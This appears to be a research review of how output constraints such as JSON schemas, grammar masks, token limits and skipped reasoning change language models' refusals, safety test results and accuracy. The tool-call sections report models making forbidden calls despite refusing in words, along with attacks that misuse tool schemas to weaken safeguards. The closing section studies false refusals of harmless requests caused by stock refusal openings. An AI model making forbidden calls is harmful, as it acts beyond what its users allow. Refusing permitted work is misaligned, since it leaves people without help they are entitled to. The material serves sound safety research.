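Better sampling doesn't restore a refusal that the schema excludes. Suppose a model receives a harmful request together with a schema that has one text field. Without the mask, it would refuse in prose 97% of the time, give harmful help in valid JSON 2% of the time, and write an objection in the JSON text field 1% of the time. Only the JSON replies are valid, and two thirds of them give harmful help, so the mask raises the rate of harmful help from 2% to 67%.

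In this example, grammar-aligned decoding and ordinary masking give the same result because the two kinds of JSON reply are identical until the text field begins. Grammar-aligned decoding preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid replies, but nearly all the refusals here were invalid.

If the field accepts only fixed values, such as "low", "medium" and "high", no refusal is valid, so the probability of a refusal is zero with either method.

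In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the model wrote an apology in the text field when the schema had one, and returned a word count of 0 when the schema accepted only an integer. OpenAI's separate refusal value stayed empty, so a program could not have told the 0 from a real count. This is one user's test and doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

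Developers can let the model refuse within the schema by adding a status field with values such as "answered" and "declined", and by allowing the other fields to be empty. The model writes the fields in sequence, and Anthropic's service puts required fields before optional ones. An optional status field would therefore come after a required answer, when the model has already given help it might have declined to give. Developers can avoid this by making the status field required and listing it first.

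The wording of the permitted values can also affect the result. Suppose that at the status field the model gives 50% to "refused", 30% to "answered", 5% to "declined" and the rest to other words. If the schema permits only "answered" and "declined", rescaling gives them 86% and 14%. The two words for refusal had 55% between them before rescaling, but most of that was on "refused", which the schema doesn't accept. Listing the permitted values in the prompt should reduce this loss.

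### No way to decline, or less inclined to?

When a model gives a harmful answer under a schema, it may have had no valid way to decline, or the format may have made it less inclined to. Developers can test this by adding a refusal option to the schema. If refusals return, the schema was blocking them. If they stay rare, the format has probably made the model less inclined to refuse, unless the wording allowed for refusals is the obstacle. Researchers can also record how much probability the model gave to a refusal before the mask removed it.

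When a schema blocks a behaviour, that behaviour tends to disappear in every model. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that a JSON schema stopped open-weight models from using tools at all. The grammar never allowed the bracket that opens a tool call, so no model could start one, however likely it was to do so without the schema.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether enforcing a grammar makes models decline less often even when the grammar allows them to decline. The test covered tool choice, not harmful requests. Lee gave three Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 200 requests in English and Korean that none of ten listed tools could handle. The correct answer was "None", which both the prompt and the grammar allowed.

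In four of the six combinations of model and language, the models correctly declined less often with the grammar than when they wrote freely. The largest drop was 29.5 percentage points, and the grammar did not clearly help in any combination. So models can become less likely to decline even when declining is a valid output.

The grammar also shortened the answers, which could have caused part of the drop. Lee therefore added a condition in which the models could use any token but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the early stop lowered the rate of correct refusals by 20.0 points and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5, so comparing only unrestricted output with grammar-constrained output would have shown almost no effect. In English, the same model declined correctly 59.0% of the time with the early stop alone and 35.5% with both the early stop and the grammar.

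The grammar helped mostly by making answers readable. Of the 698 responses to these requests that it changed from wrong to correct, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

Lee also found that the share of probability on blocked tokens predicted the loss only above about 0.48. A model about to refuse in prose would be far above that level, since nearly all of its probability is on those tokens. If safety refusals behave like Lee's "None" answers, masking would affect them strongly, but that remains to be tested, especially on models larger than these.

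### How commercial services signal a refusal

The large services can return a refusal or a block outside the schema, but they signal it differently.

| Service | Refusal by the model | Block by a filter or classifier | Can it override the schema? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate refusal value | Label "content_filter" | Yes |
| Anthropic | Ordinary text | Label "refusal" | Yes, when labelled "refusal" |
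| Google | No separate value | Error, or label "SAFETY" | Yes, but only a block |

On OpenAI's service, a program has to check the refusal value to detect a refusal, because in OpenAI's example the label for why the reply ended is "stop", the same as for a complete answer. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how a refusal gets past the mask.

The refusal value is meant for safety refusals, not for input that doesn't fit the schema. OpenAI warns that the model will still try to fill in the fields for such input and may invent values. The company suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence instead.

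Anthropic's documentation is less clear about refusals by the model itself. A refusal overrides the schema when the reply is labelled "refusal", but Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* reserves that label for safety classifiers and describes the model's own refusals as standard text responses. If no classifier intervenes, the grammar presumably applies to that text, so the model would have to decline within the schema. A labelled refusal arrives as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it.

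Google offers developers the least help with a model's own refusals. Its *Structured output* describes no refusal value and tells developers to check the returned values themselves. *GenerateContentResponse* lists the reasons a reply can end, including several for blocked content but none for a refusal by the model. A Gemini model that declines would therefore have to do so in one of the schema's fields.

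Google's filters work separately from the model. *Safety settings* describes a programming interface in which a blocked request fails with an error and returns no content. *Safety and content filters* describes another, in which the reply ends with the label "SAFETY" and the service deletes its content. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, though some protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material, are always on. With the default settings, most refusals would have to come from the model.

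### Refusing in words but making the tool call

A tool call is a structured output that triggers an action. The model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, such as an account number and an amount, and a program carries out the request. Researchers have shown that people can misuse tool-call schemas to weaken a model's safeguards, and *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites success rates above 90% for such attacks on earlier models.

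Their own study tests whether a model that refuses in words also refrains from making the tool call. The models had tools available but could always decline in prose, so any harmful calls reflect the models' tendencies rather than a mask on which tokens they could produce.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of early 2026 in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. The tools were simulated and returned made-up private data. In each field, five of the seven harmful scenarios used a technique for getting around refusals, and the other two were plain requests. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was forbidden. The table gives shares of all harmful interactions.

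| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety prompt | Refused but called, neutral prompt | Refused but called, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% |

"Refused but called" can be low because a model seldom refuses, so the share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call is more informative. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 interactions in which it refused (79%). The figure was 7% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models.

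These cases are not all contradictions. Cartagena and Teixeira checked for a refusal only in the final message, after the tool calls. A model may have looked up the records, seen that they were private and then declined to share them. That is still a failure if the call itself does damage, such as sending money, but a lesser one if it only retrieves data. In a third of the runs, the software also blocked forbidden calls and told the model so, which could have prompted the model to refuse afterwards.

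Claude's low rate came largely from avoiding tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of the harmful interactions. When they did use tools, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, so avoiding tools can show good judgement.

When Claude made a forbidden call, its reasoning often showed that it had recognised the risk. An exploratory, automated keyword search classified 222 of 254 such cases this way, but its error rate is unknown, so the exact share is uncertain. In one case, Claude identified the prompt as an attempt at manipulation in its reasoning, but relied on the tools' access controls to stop anything improper.

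### Comparing the same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided the problem of refusals that come after the call by using separate conversations. They gave five open models each harmful request once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. For the requests each model refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe call when it had tools.

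| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Same, with a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The first two columns of figures combine three system prompts, and the last column covers only the prompt that stressed safety. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but on the requests each had refused, Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often as Llama. A model's refusal rate in chat therefore poorly predicts what it will do with tools.

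Command R7B's low rate is misleading because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The presence of tools may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts in the tool condition also asked the model to use particular tools, while the chat prompts didn't mention any. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from that of the wording.

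They also measured the models' internal activations along the refusal direction. With tools available, these activations were weaker in four of the five models, while Llama showed no clear change. Unsafe calls were more likely when the activations were weaker. In a randomly chosen pair of one safe and one unsafe run, the unsafe run had the weaker activations 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that the models were less inclined to refuse when they had tools.

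Restoring the signal to its level in chat undid only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It undid 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls. In most of these reversals, the model made no call. When a model still made a call, that call was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call much more than whether the call is safe.

This evidence is weaker for Qwen and Gemma. Removing the direction made them refuse more often in chat, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found that removing it largely stopped refusals. In these two models, the direction may not represent refusal in any simple sense.

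Teaching a model to refuse in prose sometimes makes it refuse tool calls too. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several small open models on refusals in plain text. In three combinations of model and training method, the training reduced harmful tool calls while the models still made 95% to 99% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools on harmless requests. The researchers did only one training run for each combination of model and method, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

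## What is lost when a reply or its reasoning is cut short?

A schema can prevent a refusal by blocking its tokens, and a length limit can do so by ending the reply before the refusal starts.

Shortening the output can also change the text that remains, depending on how the developer does it. If the model doesn't know about a hard token limit, it writes what it would have written without one until the software stops it. A request for a short answer is part of the prompt, so it can change every word. Skipping or cutting the reasoning stage changes the text that comes before the answer, which can change the answer too.

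### A warning at token 300

Suppose someone asks how to remove limescale from a bathroom. The full reply would explain how to use vinegar and, at token 300, include a warning that mixing vinegar with bleach releases toxic chlorine gas. If the limit is 256 tokens, the user gets sound instructions but no sign that a warning was coming.

Cutting a reply short can also make a safety test's results misleading. The table shows three invented replies to a harmful request, scored on their first 256 tokens by phrase matching and by a judge that reads the content accurately.

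| Full reply | Phrase matching, first 256 tokens | Accurate judge, first 256 tokens | Correct verdict on full reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless background, refusal from token 300 | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Refusal, harmful help from token 300 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| Harmful help, refusal from token 300 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

Phrase matching, which checks a reply for common refusal wording, overstates harm when the reply is cut off before the model refuses. If the cutoff comes before the harmful help, even an accurate judge will miss it. Phrase matching can also be wrong on a full reply, because it counts a reply that helps first and refuses afterwards as a refusal, even though the refusal doesn't undo the harm.

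Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that changing the number of generated tokens could shift an attack success rate based on phrase matching by up to 30%. Earlier studies had used different lengths, so their results were not comparable. *HarmBench* fixed the length at 512 tokens and also tested how well classifiers handled replies that refuse first and then comply.

Some tests still use much shorter replies. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) used a benchmark with replies cut at 150 tokens. Its judge had to accept a cut reply as a valid answer if it contained real content, and to reject one that only acknowledged the request. This rule stops the judge from rejecting an answer just because it is unfinished, but the judge still misses any refusal or warning that would have come after the cut.

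Token limits also break structured output. Constrained decoding ensures that the text so far could still become valid, but not that the model will finish it. If the limit falls inside a list of ten items, the program may receive six items and no closing bracket. An error is better than a repair here, because if the program adds the bracket, the six items look like a complete list. Any warnings field at the end of the schema would also be missing.

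### Which replies does a limit cut?

Refusals are usually short, so a length limit mostly truncates replies that comply. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) found that refusing typically halved the length of a reply, and that refusals from Llama models were 5–6% of the normal length. In *SafeChain* (2025), Jiang, Xu and colleagues found that unsafe replies from reasoning models tended to be longer than safe ones.

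Discarding unfinished replies can make a model look safer. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and helps with 40, and a length limit cuts off 20 of the 40 harmful replies. The true rate of harmful help is 40%. Discarding the 20 unfinished replies lowers the measured rate to 20 out of 80, or 25%.

The same token limit can cut off some of one model's replies and none of another's. In *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, a limit of 7,168 tokens cut off 12–13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies but none of GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Gemini wrote two to three times as much as the other two on the same prompts and sometimes repeated a character until it reached the limit.

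As a precaution, testers can analyse the results with and without the cut replies, as *TAF-MED* (2026) did in a study of medical refusals. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calculated how much the score changes when the cut replies are dropped, by multiplying the share of replies that were cut by the difference in pass rate between cut and complete replies. The change exceeded the study's threshold in only one case, where it reached 0.10 because a Qwen3 model got stuck producing accent marks.

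A small product doesn't prove that the limit was harmless, though. Suppose the limit cuts 20% of replies, and cut and complete replies each pass half the time. The product is zero, but if every cut reply would have failed when finished, the pass rate without the limit would be 40% instead of 50%.

*GVS5H* (2026) measured the effect of a limit more directly in a coding experiment. The researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 250,000 tokens, then scored the same outputs as if the limit had been 128,000. The success rate fell from 70.0% to 66.8%, and the number of runs without any code rose from 21 to 35 out of 500. Outputs can also lack code for other reasons. Of the nine outputs without code from the Claude model Fable 5, six were safety refusals.

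Software can try to leave out only redundant text instead of stopping at a fixed length. In *Beyond Truncation* (2026), researchers read 936 automatic omissions and found that 59.4% had lost content or damaged the form of the answer. Some had removed the answer itself, such as "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na", because it looked like a restatement of the question. A language model used as a judge classified about nine in ten of the harmful omissions as recoverable. A more cautious version of the software made far fewer omissions, but 37 of its 363 omissions on new data were still harmful.

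### What happens when the prompt asks for a short answer?

Asking a model to be brief can affect whether it accepts a false premise. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, asked 17 models questions based on satirical articles. One question assumed that a foreign country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model passed if it didn't present the invented story as fact. Some system prompts were neutral, and others asked for a brief answer or one "in a few words".

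Asking for brief answers significantly changed the results of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lowered performance by up to 20%. The other six, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change. Each model gave only about 440 answers with each type of prompt, so the test could easily have missed a drop of a few percentage points.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the explanation a model needs to reject a false claim. This can't be the whole reason, because a model can reject one in three words: "That never happened." A request for a few words may also make the model more likely to give the kind of answer the question asks for, such as the name of a country, much as a request for a single letter makes it more likely to pick an option. *Phare* doesn't test this second possibility. It also doesn't count caveats, so it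 is only indirect evidence that short answers lose them.

These results concern only false premises, and the study left out reasoning models. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) found that asking for brevity had mixed effects on answers to ordinary questions. It compared answers from ten small models with reference answers, measuring precision (the share of the model's answer that matched the reference) and recall (the share of the reference that the answer covered). The request raised precision in seven models and lowered recall in six. For Gemma 2 9B, precision rose from 21.3 to 41.5 and recall fell from 57.0 to 46.0. These scores measure shared wording, so they don't show whether the missing parts were caveats or whether the remaining text was correct.

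*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers tended to be longer, possibly because a model adds detail to keep a false claim coherent. The model determined the length of these answers, so the correlation doesn't show that asking for a shorter answer would correct the error.

Models are hard to compare when asked to be brief because some shorten their answers more than others. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened replies by 60% in large models, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but by only 15% in small ones. Brevity also changed which models performed best in that study. A developer therefore has to test a request for brevity on the specific model and task.

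### Is a model safer without its reasoning?

Jiang and colleagues tested how reasoning length affects safety in six smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They compared normal reasoning with an empty reasoning stage, a short fixed sentence in place of the reasoning, and forced extra reasoning. To force extra reasoning, the software kept the model from finishing its reasoning until it had tried to finish ten times or written 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe replies to 310 harmful requests for three of the models.

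| Model | Normal | Empty | Short sentence | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| R1-70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

The models were by far the safest with empty reasoning, and safer with extended reasoning than with normal reasoning. Empty reasoning was also the safest on 250 requests worded to get around refusals, where 89% to 99% of replies were safe, depending on which of the six models was tested.

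Part of this gain comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer together, so emptying the reasoning stage removed one place where harmful text could appear. When they judged the two parts separately on the first set of requests, both were safe in 41.1% of replies. In another 22.4%, the reasoning was unsafe but the answer was safe. Judging only the answers would have raised the safe share to 63.5%. All six models scored above 95% safe with empty reasoning, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole improvement.

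As with prefilled reasoning, how much the unsafe text matters depends on whether users can read it.

Later studies that judged only the answers found smaller and less consistent effects. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models of different sizes. Reasoning made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier, but it made mid-sized models safer. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to a stronger tendency to help, but they didn't test this separately from size.

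Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, also tested harmless requests. Including these can show whether a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more of everything. They used four open models, 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, and generated 32 replies to each request with reasoning and 32 without. For 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, the majority outcome was the same with and without reasoning.

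Where the outcome changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly complied more often when they reasoned, giving more harmful help but fewer false refusals. GPT-OSS-20B refused more often when it reasoned, including more harmless requests. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning at fixed fractions of its natural length and generated eight answers from each cut version. If a share q of the eight answers refused, they measured disagreement as

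4q(1 − q).

This measure is 1 when half of the answers are refusals and 0 when all have the same outcome. At q = 0.95, it is 0.19. The average was below 0.2 even when only the first fifth of the reasoning remained. In these models, the first part of the reasoning therefore largely determines whether the answer will be a refusal, and cutting the rest seldom changes the outcome. Forcing the models to reason beyond their natural stopping point also changed little, unlike in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

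Gao and colleagues found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer, but Ri and colleagues found that it made Qwen3-8B comply more with harmful requests. The requests may explain the difference. Most of the harmful requests in Ri and colleagues' test were worded to get round refusals, while Gao and colleagues drew theirs from a broader collection. Reasoning might help a model recognise a plainly worded harmful request but also give it more opportunity to accept a disguised one, though neither study tested this.

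### Why shorter reasoning helps one model and harms another

The answer depends on the reasoning that comes before it. If r is a piece of reasoning that the model might write, the overall probability of a refusal is

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(refuse | x, r),

where the sum runs over all possible pieces of reasoning. Skipping the reasoning replaces this average with the probability of a refusal after an empty reasoning stage. Whether the model becomes safer depends on which is higher.

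Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 95% of the time when its reasoning checks for harm, 20% when its reasoning only plans an answer, and 70% when it doesn't reason. If it checks for harm 90% of the time when it reasons, it refuses 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5% of the time, so skipping the reasoning makes it less safe by lowering refusals to 70%. If it checks only 30% of the time, it refuses 42.5% of harmful requests, and skipping the reasoning makes it safer.

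GPT-OSS-120B resembles the first case. According to Struppek and colleagues, it typically begins its reasoning on borderline requests with a brief safety analysis. It also resisted prefills much better when it reasoned first than when it didn't. The R1 models are closer to the second case, since their reasoning often contained harmful text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that without reasoning, the models fall back on a basic tendency to refuse. It is unclear where that tendency came from, because all six models became much safer without reasoning, but only R1-70B was built on a model that had already had assistant training.

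Models also need more reasoning to detect the harm in some requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B long texts with the harmful aim spread over several places. More reasoning made the model safer at every text length, though each increase helped less than the one before. The model may answer without detecting the harm if its reasoning ends before it has connected the pieces.

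Training affects which parts of a model's output help it refuse. When *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed the reasoning from the refusals used to train Qwen3 models, the models became less safe and worse at reasoning.

### What skipping the reasoning costs in accuracy

Skipping the reasoning can make a model much less useful, even when it improves safety. Struppek and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, of which it normally solved 96.2%. When they left the reasoning stage empty and prefilled the answer, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost all the prefills they tested. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the average drop was 14.8 points.

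The empty reasoning stage was the same each time, so the wide range must come largely from the prefills. The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose from skipping its reasoning alone. Two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on MATH-500 with most prefills, but the researchers had not removed the models' reasoning.

A model that loses much of its mathematical ability can still be dangerous. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests call for facts rather than reasoning, so skipping the reasoning may weaken refusal without making the harmful answer much less useful.

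Developers can no longer make this trade-off on some of the newest models. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that reasoning is always on and that a request to disable it returns an error. On the previous model, Opus 5, developers could turn it off except at the highest effort settings. On Opus 5.5, they can only lower the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, and can't set a separate token budget for reasoning. Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same setting, so Anthropic advises developers to leave room for the reasoning in the overall token limit. If that limit is too low, the reasoning can use up the tokens the answer needs.

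## How do output constraints and their removal affect usefulness?

Developers accept these risks because a constrained reply is easier to use. If a program expects JSON, even one sentence before the opening brace can stop it from parsing the reply.

Anthropic's old prefilling guide suggested starting the reply with an opening brace to skip the preamble. It also suggested starting role-play replies with the character's name in square brackets, which helped Claude stay in character, even in long conversations. Anthropic wrote that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve results where Claude was performing badly, but the guide contains no measurements.

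The guide's code example shows that a prefill can determine the content of a reply as well as its form. The user asks for Claude's favourite colour, but the prefill already names green, so Claude only has to supply the reason.

Developers could also combine constraints. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* pairs a prefill with a limit of one token, so the model adds only the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Sorting customer messages this way takes one output token per message and almost no parsing.

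When developers wanted the model to take an action, they could force a tool call. The model then had to call one of the listed tools, or a specific one, so the program never had to handle an answer in prose.

### How much accuracy does a format cost?

Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that several models of that time solved fewer reasoning problems when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally reduced performance more. Performance on some classification tasks improved with a required format. On one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered without working through the problem first.

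The company .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that the prompts for formatted answers had been worse than those for free text. When it reran the reasoning tasks on a small Llama model with better prompts, the model did slightly better with a schema than without one. The company had a commercial interest in that result, but its objection was fair, because a difference between the prompts could have caused the drop in performance.

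*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much ten newer models' scores drop when they must answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. The "format tax" is a model's score in free text minus its score in a required format. The researchers also gave credit for correct answers in broken formats, so that the scores would measure reasoning rather than compliance with the format.

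The table shows average results on the three reasoning tasks, with the models' reasoning stage switched off. The last two columns give the change in percentage points, first when the prompt only asked for the format and then when constrained decoding also enforced it.

| Model | Accuracy in free text | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
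| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open-weight, and all of them lost accuracy on average. Lee and colleagues compared the answers question by question in 144 combinations of model, task, format and enforcement. The format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 combinations and raised it in 4.

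Some of the gains from required formats come from poor answers in free text. OLMo-3.1-32B seemed to do better on logic puzzles when given a required format, but 16% of its free-text replies were guesses with no reasoning. The format prevented such guesses by requiring the model to fill in a reasoning field.

### Does the loss come from the request or from the mask?

Much research has tried to correct the distortion that masking causes. Lee and colleagues measured the mask's effect by keeping the prompt the same and switching only the mask on or off. Across the open-weight models, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask. Even perfect grammar-aligned decoding could therefore recover only the smaller part of the loss on these tasks.

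Developers use the mask to get valid output, and it raised the valid share from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free text. Accuracy alone understates the mask's usefulness to developers, because a program usually can't use a right answer in broken JSON. If right answers were equally common in valid and invalid output, about 32% of replies would be both valid and right without the mask (0.557 × 0.573), compared with about 51% with it (0.922 × 0.557).

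Requiring a format seems to cause errors partly by changing how much the model writes. In about 110,000 pairs of answers, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than their free-text versions. Right answers turned wrong least often when the length hardly changed, and more than 40% of the time when it grew or shrank the most. The pattern was the same with and without the mask. Harder questions could produce both larger changes in length and more errors, so the correlation doesn't prove that length was the cause.

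Individual answers changed much more than the average loss suggests. About a quarter of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when a format was required. Accuracy fell by only a few points because the format also turned many wrong answers into right ones. Adding a schema to a working program is therefore likely to change some of its answers, even if the overall score barely moves.

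### Reasoning first, format second

Most of the loss remained even when the instructions included examples and descriptions of the schema. Two other methods worked better, and both let the model finish its reasoning before it had to produce the format.

In the first method, the model answers in free text, then converts that answer into the required format in response to a second request. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The method roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait for two replies.

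The second method is to switch on the model's reasoning stage. This improved results in 43 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, but worsened them in 11. Some of that gain occurs because reasoning helps with any difficult problem. However, when free-text answers also had a reasoning stage, the format reduced accuracy only slightly.

When five models wrote directly in LaTeX, a judge model scored their texts between 4.8 and 15.7 points lower than free text. The scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the LaTeX commands before judging, so the prose itself had become worse. Writing first and formatting afterwards cut the loss to between 0.5 and 7.0 points. Adding a reasoning stage instead left the loss about as large as when the models wrote directly in LaTeX.

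### Why recent closed models lose so little

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and they sometimes did better on logic puzzles. GPT-5.4-nano's puzzle score rose by 7 to 14 points, depending on the format. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles that GPT-5.4-nano and Grok solved only when asked for a format, and found that most of the free-text failures were real reasoning errors. The template therefore seems to have helped the models work through the clues in order.

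These models show that a required format doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but they don't show how their makers achieved this. The companies may have trained them on structured output, or the ability may come from better training in general. The sample is also small, with four closed models from three companies, all small or fast versions. The older GPT-5-nano still lost 5.2 points.

GPT-5.4-nano did well with enforced JSON, but enforced XML cut its mathematics score by 59 points. With XML, it often put a placeholder about how to proceed in the answer field instead of solving the problem. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% on an XML prompt where GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

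Output constraints can help when the format is part of the answer. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which grammar constraints made models better at translating sentences into formal logic, where an invalid formula is wrong. They also expect constraints to hurt performance less on simple data extraction, which needs little reasoning.

### When a schema stops tool calls

When a model returns valid JSON, it is hard to notice that the answer is wrong or that the model should have looked it up first. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, began with a commercial assistant that had stopped calling its tools but still returned JSON that matched the schema. When they removed only the schema, the model called its tools again.

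Models that could call tools stopped doing so when they also had to output JSON. Researchers reproduced this in several model families and traced it to the mask that enforces the format, which never let a tool call begin. For example, a travel assistant that has to report the next train as JSON can't query the timetable, but the schema still requires a departure time, so the assistant has to make one up. A developer who tests tool calls and JSON output separately will miss the problem, because each works on its own.

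Li and colleagues also hypothesize that models may prioritize the schema over taking action, but this is hard to test while the mask blocks tool calls regardless.

Their remedy again separates the work from the formatting, with the model first calling its tools without an output schema and a second pass converting the result to JSON. This restored tool calls without retraining. A grammar that allows either a tool call or the final JSON object should also solve the problem, since blocked tokens cause it.

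### How a stock refusal causes false refusals

Developers can also impose an opening through training, by starting every example refusal with the same words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether this contributes to false refusals. They split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as an apology, and the reasons that followed. They then trained four pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, varying only the form of the refusals.

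The table gives results for two of the models. The harmless prompts only sound dangerous, and the harmful ones come from a test set called MaliciousInstruct. A good model answers many of the harmless prompts and few of the harmful ones.

| Refusals in training | Harmless answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless answered, Mistral-7B | Harmful answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answered, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
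| Statement, then reasons | 40% | 52% | 2% | 0% |
| Statement only | 46% | 55% | 2% | 1% |
| Reasons, then statement | 56% | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 65% | 76% | 6% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 75% | 84% | 5% | 8% |

Removing the stock statement let Llama answer 65% of the harmless prompts instead of 40%. Just moving the statement to the end raised the figure to 56%. The models also answered a few more harmful requests. On four other safety tests, which included disguised requests, models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on the full refusals.

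To explain the result, Kim and Kim treat a prompt x as carrying two signals:

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x).

The first is the prompt's meaning, and the second is its wording. This is a way of thinking about the problem, not something they measured inside the models.

A template becomes a cue because every refusal opens the same way, so the model can predict the opening from any sign that a refusal is coming. In the training data, an alarming phrase such as "blow up" may be enough. The reasons for refusing vary by request, so predicting them depends more on what the user actually wants.

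After training on full refusals, a question about blowing up a balloon can trigger the same opening as one about blowing up a house. That opening then influences the rest of the reply, as a prefill does. In Kim and Kim's example, the model trained on full refusals apologises and won't explain how to inflate a balloon. The model trained only on reasons gives instructions for the balloon and explains why blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous.

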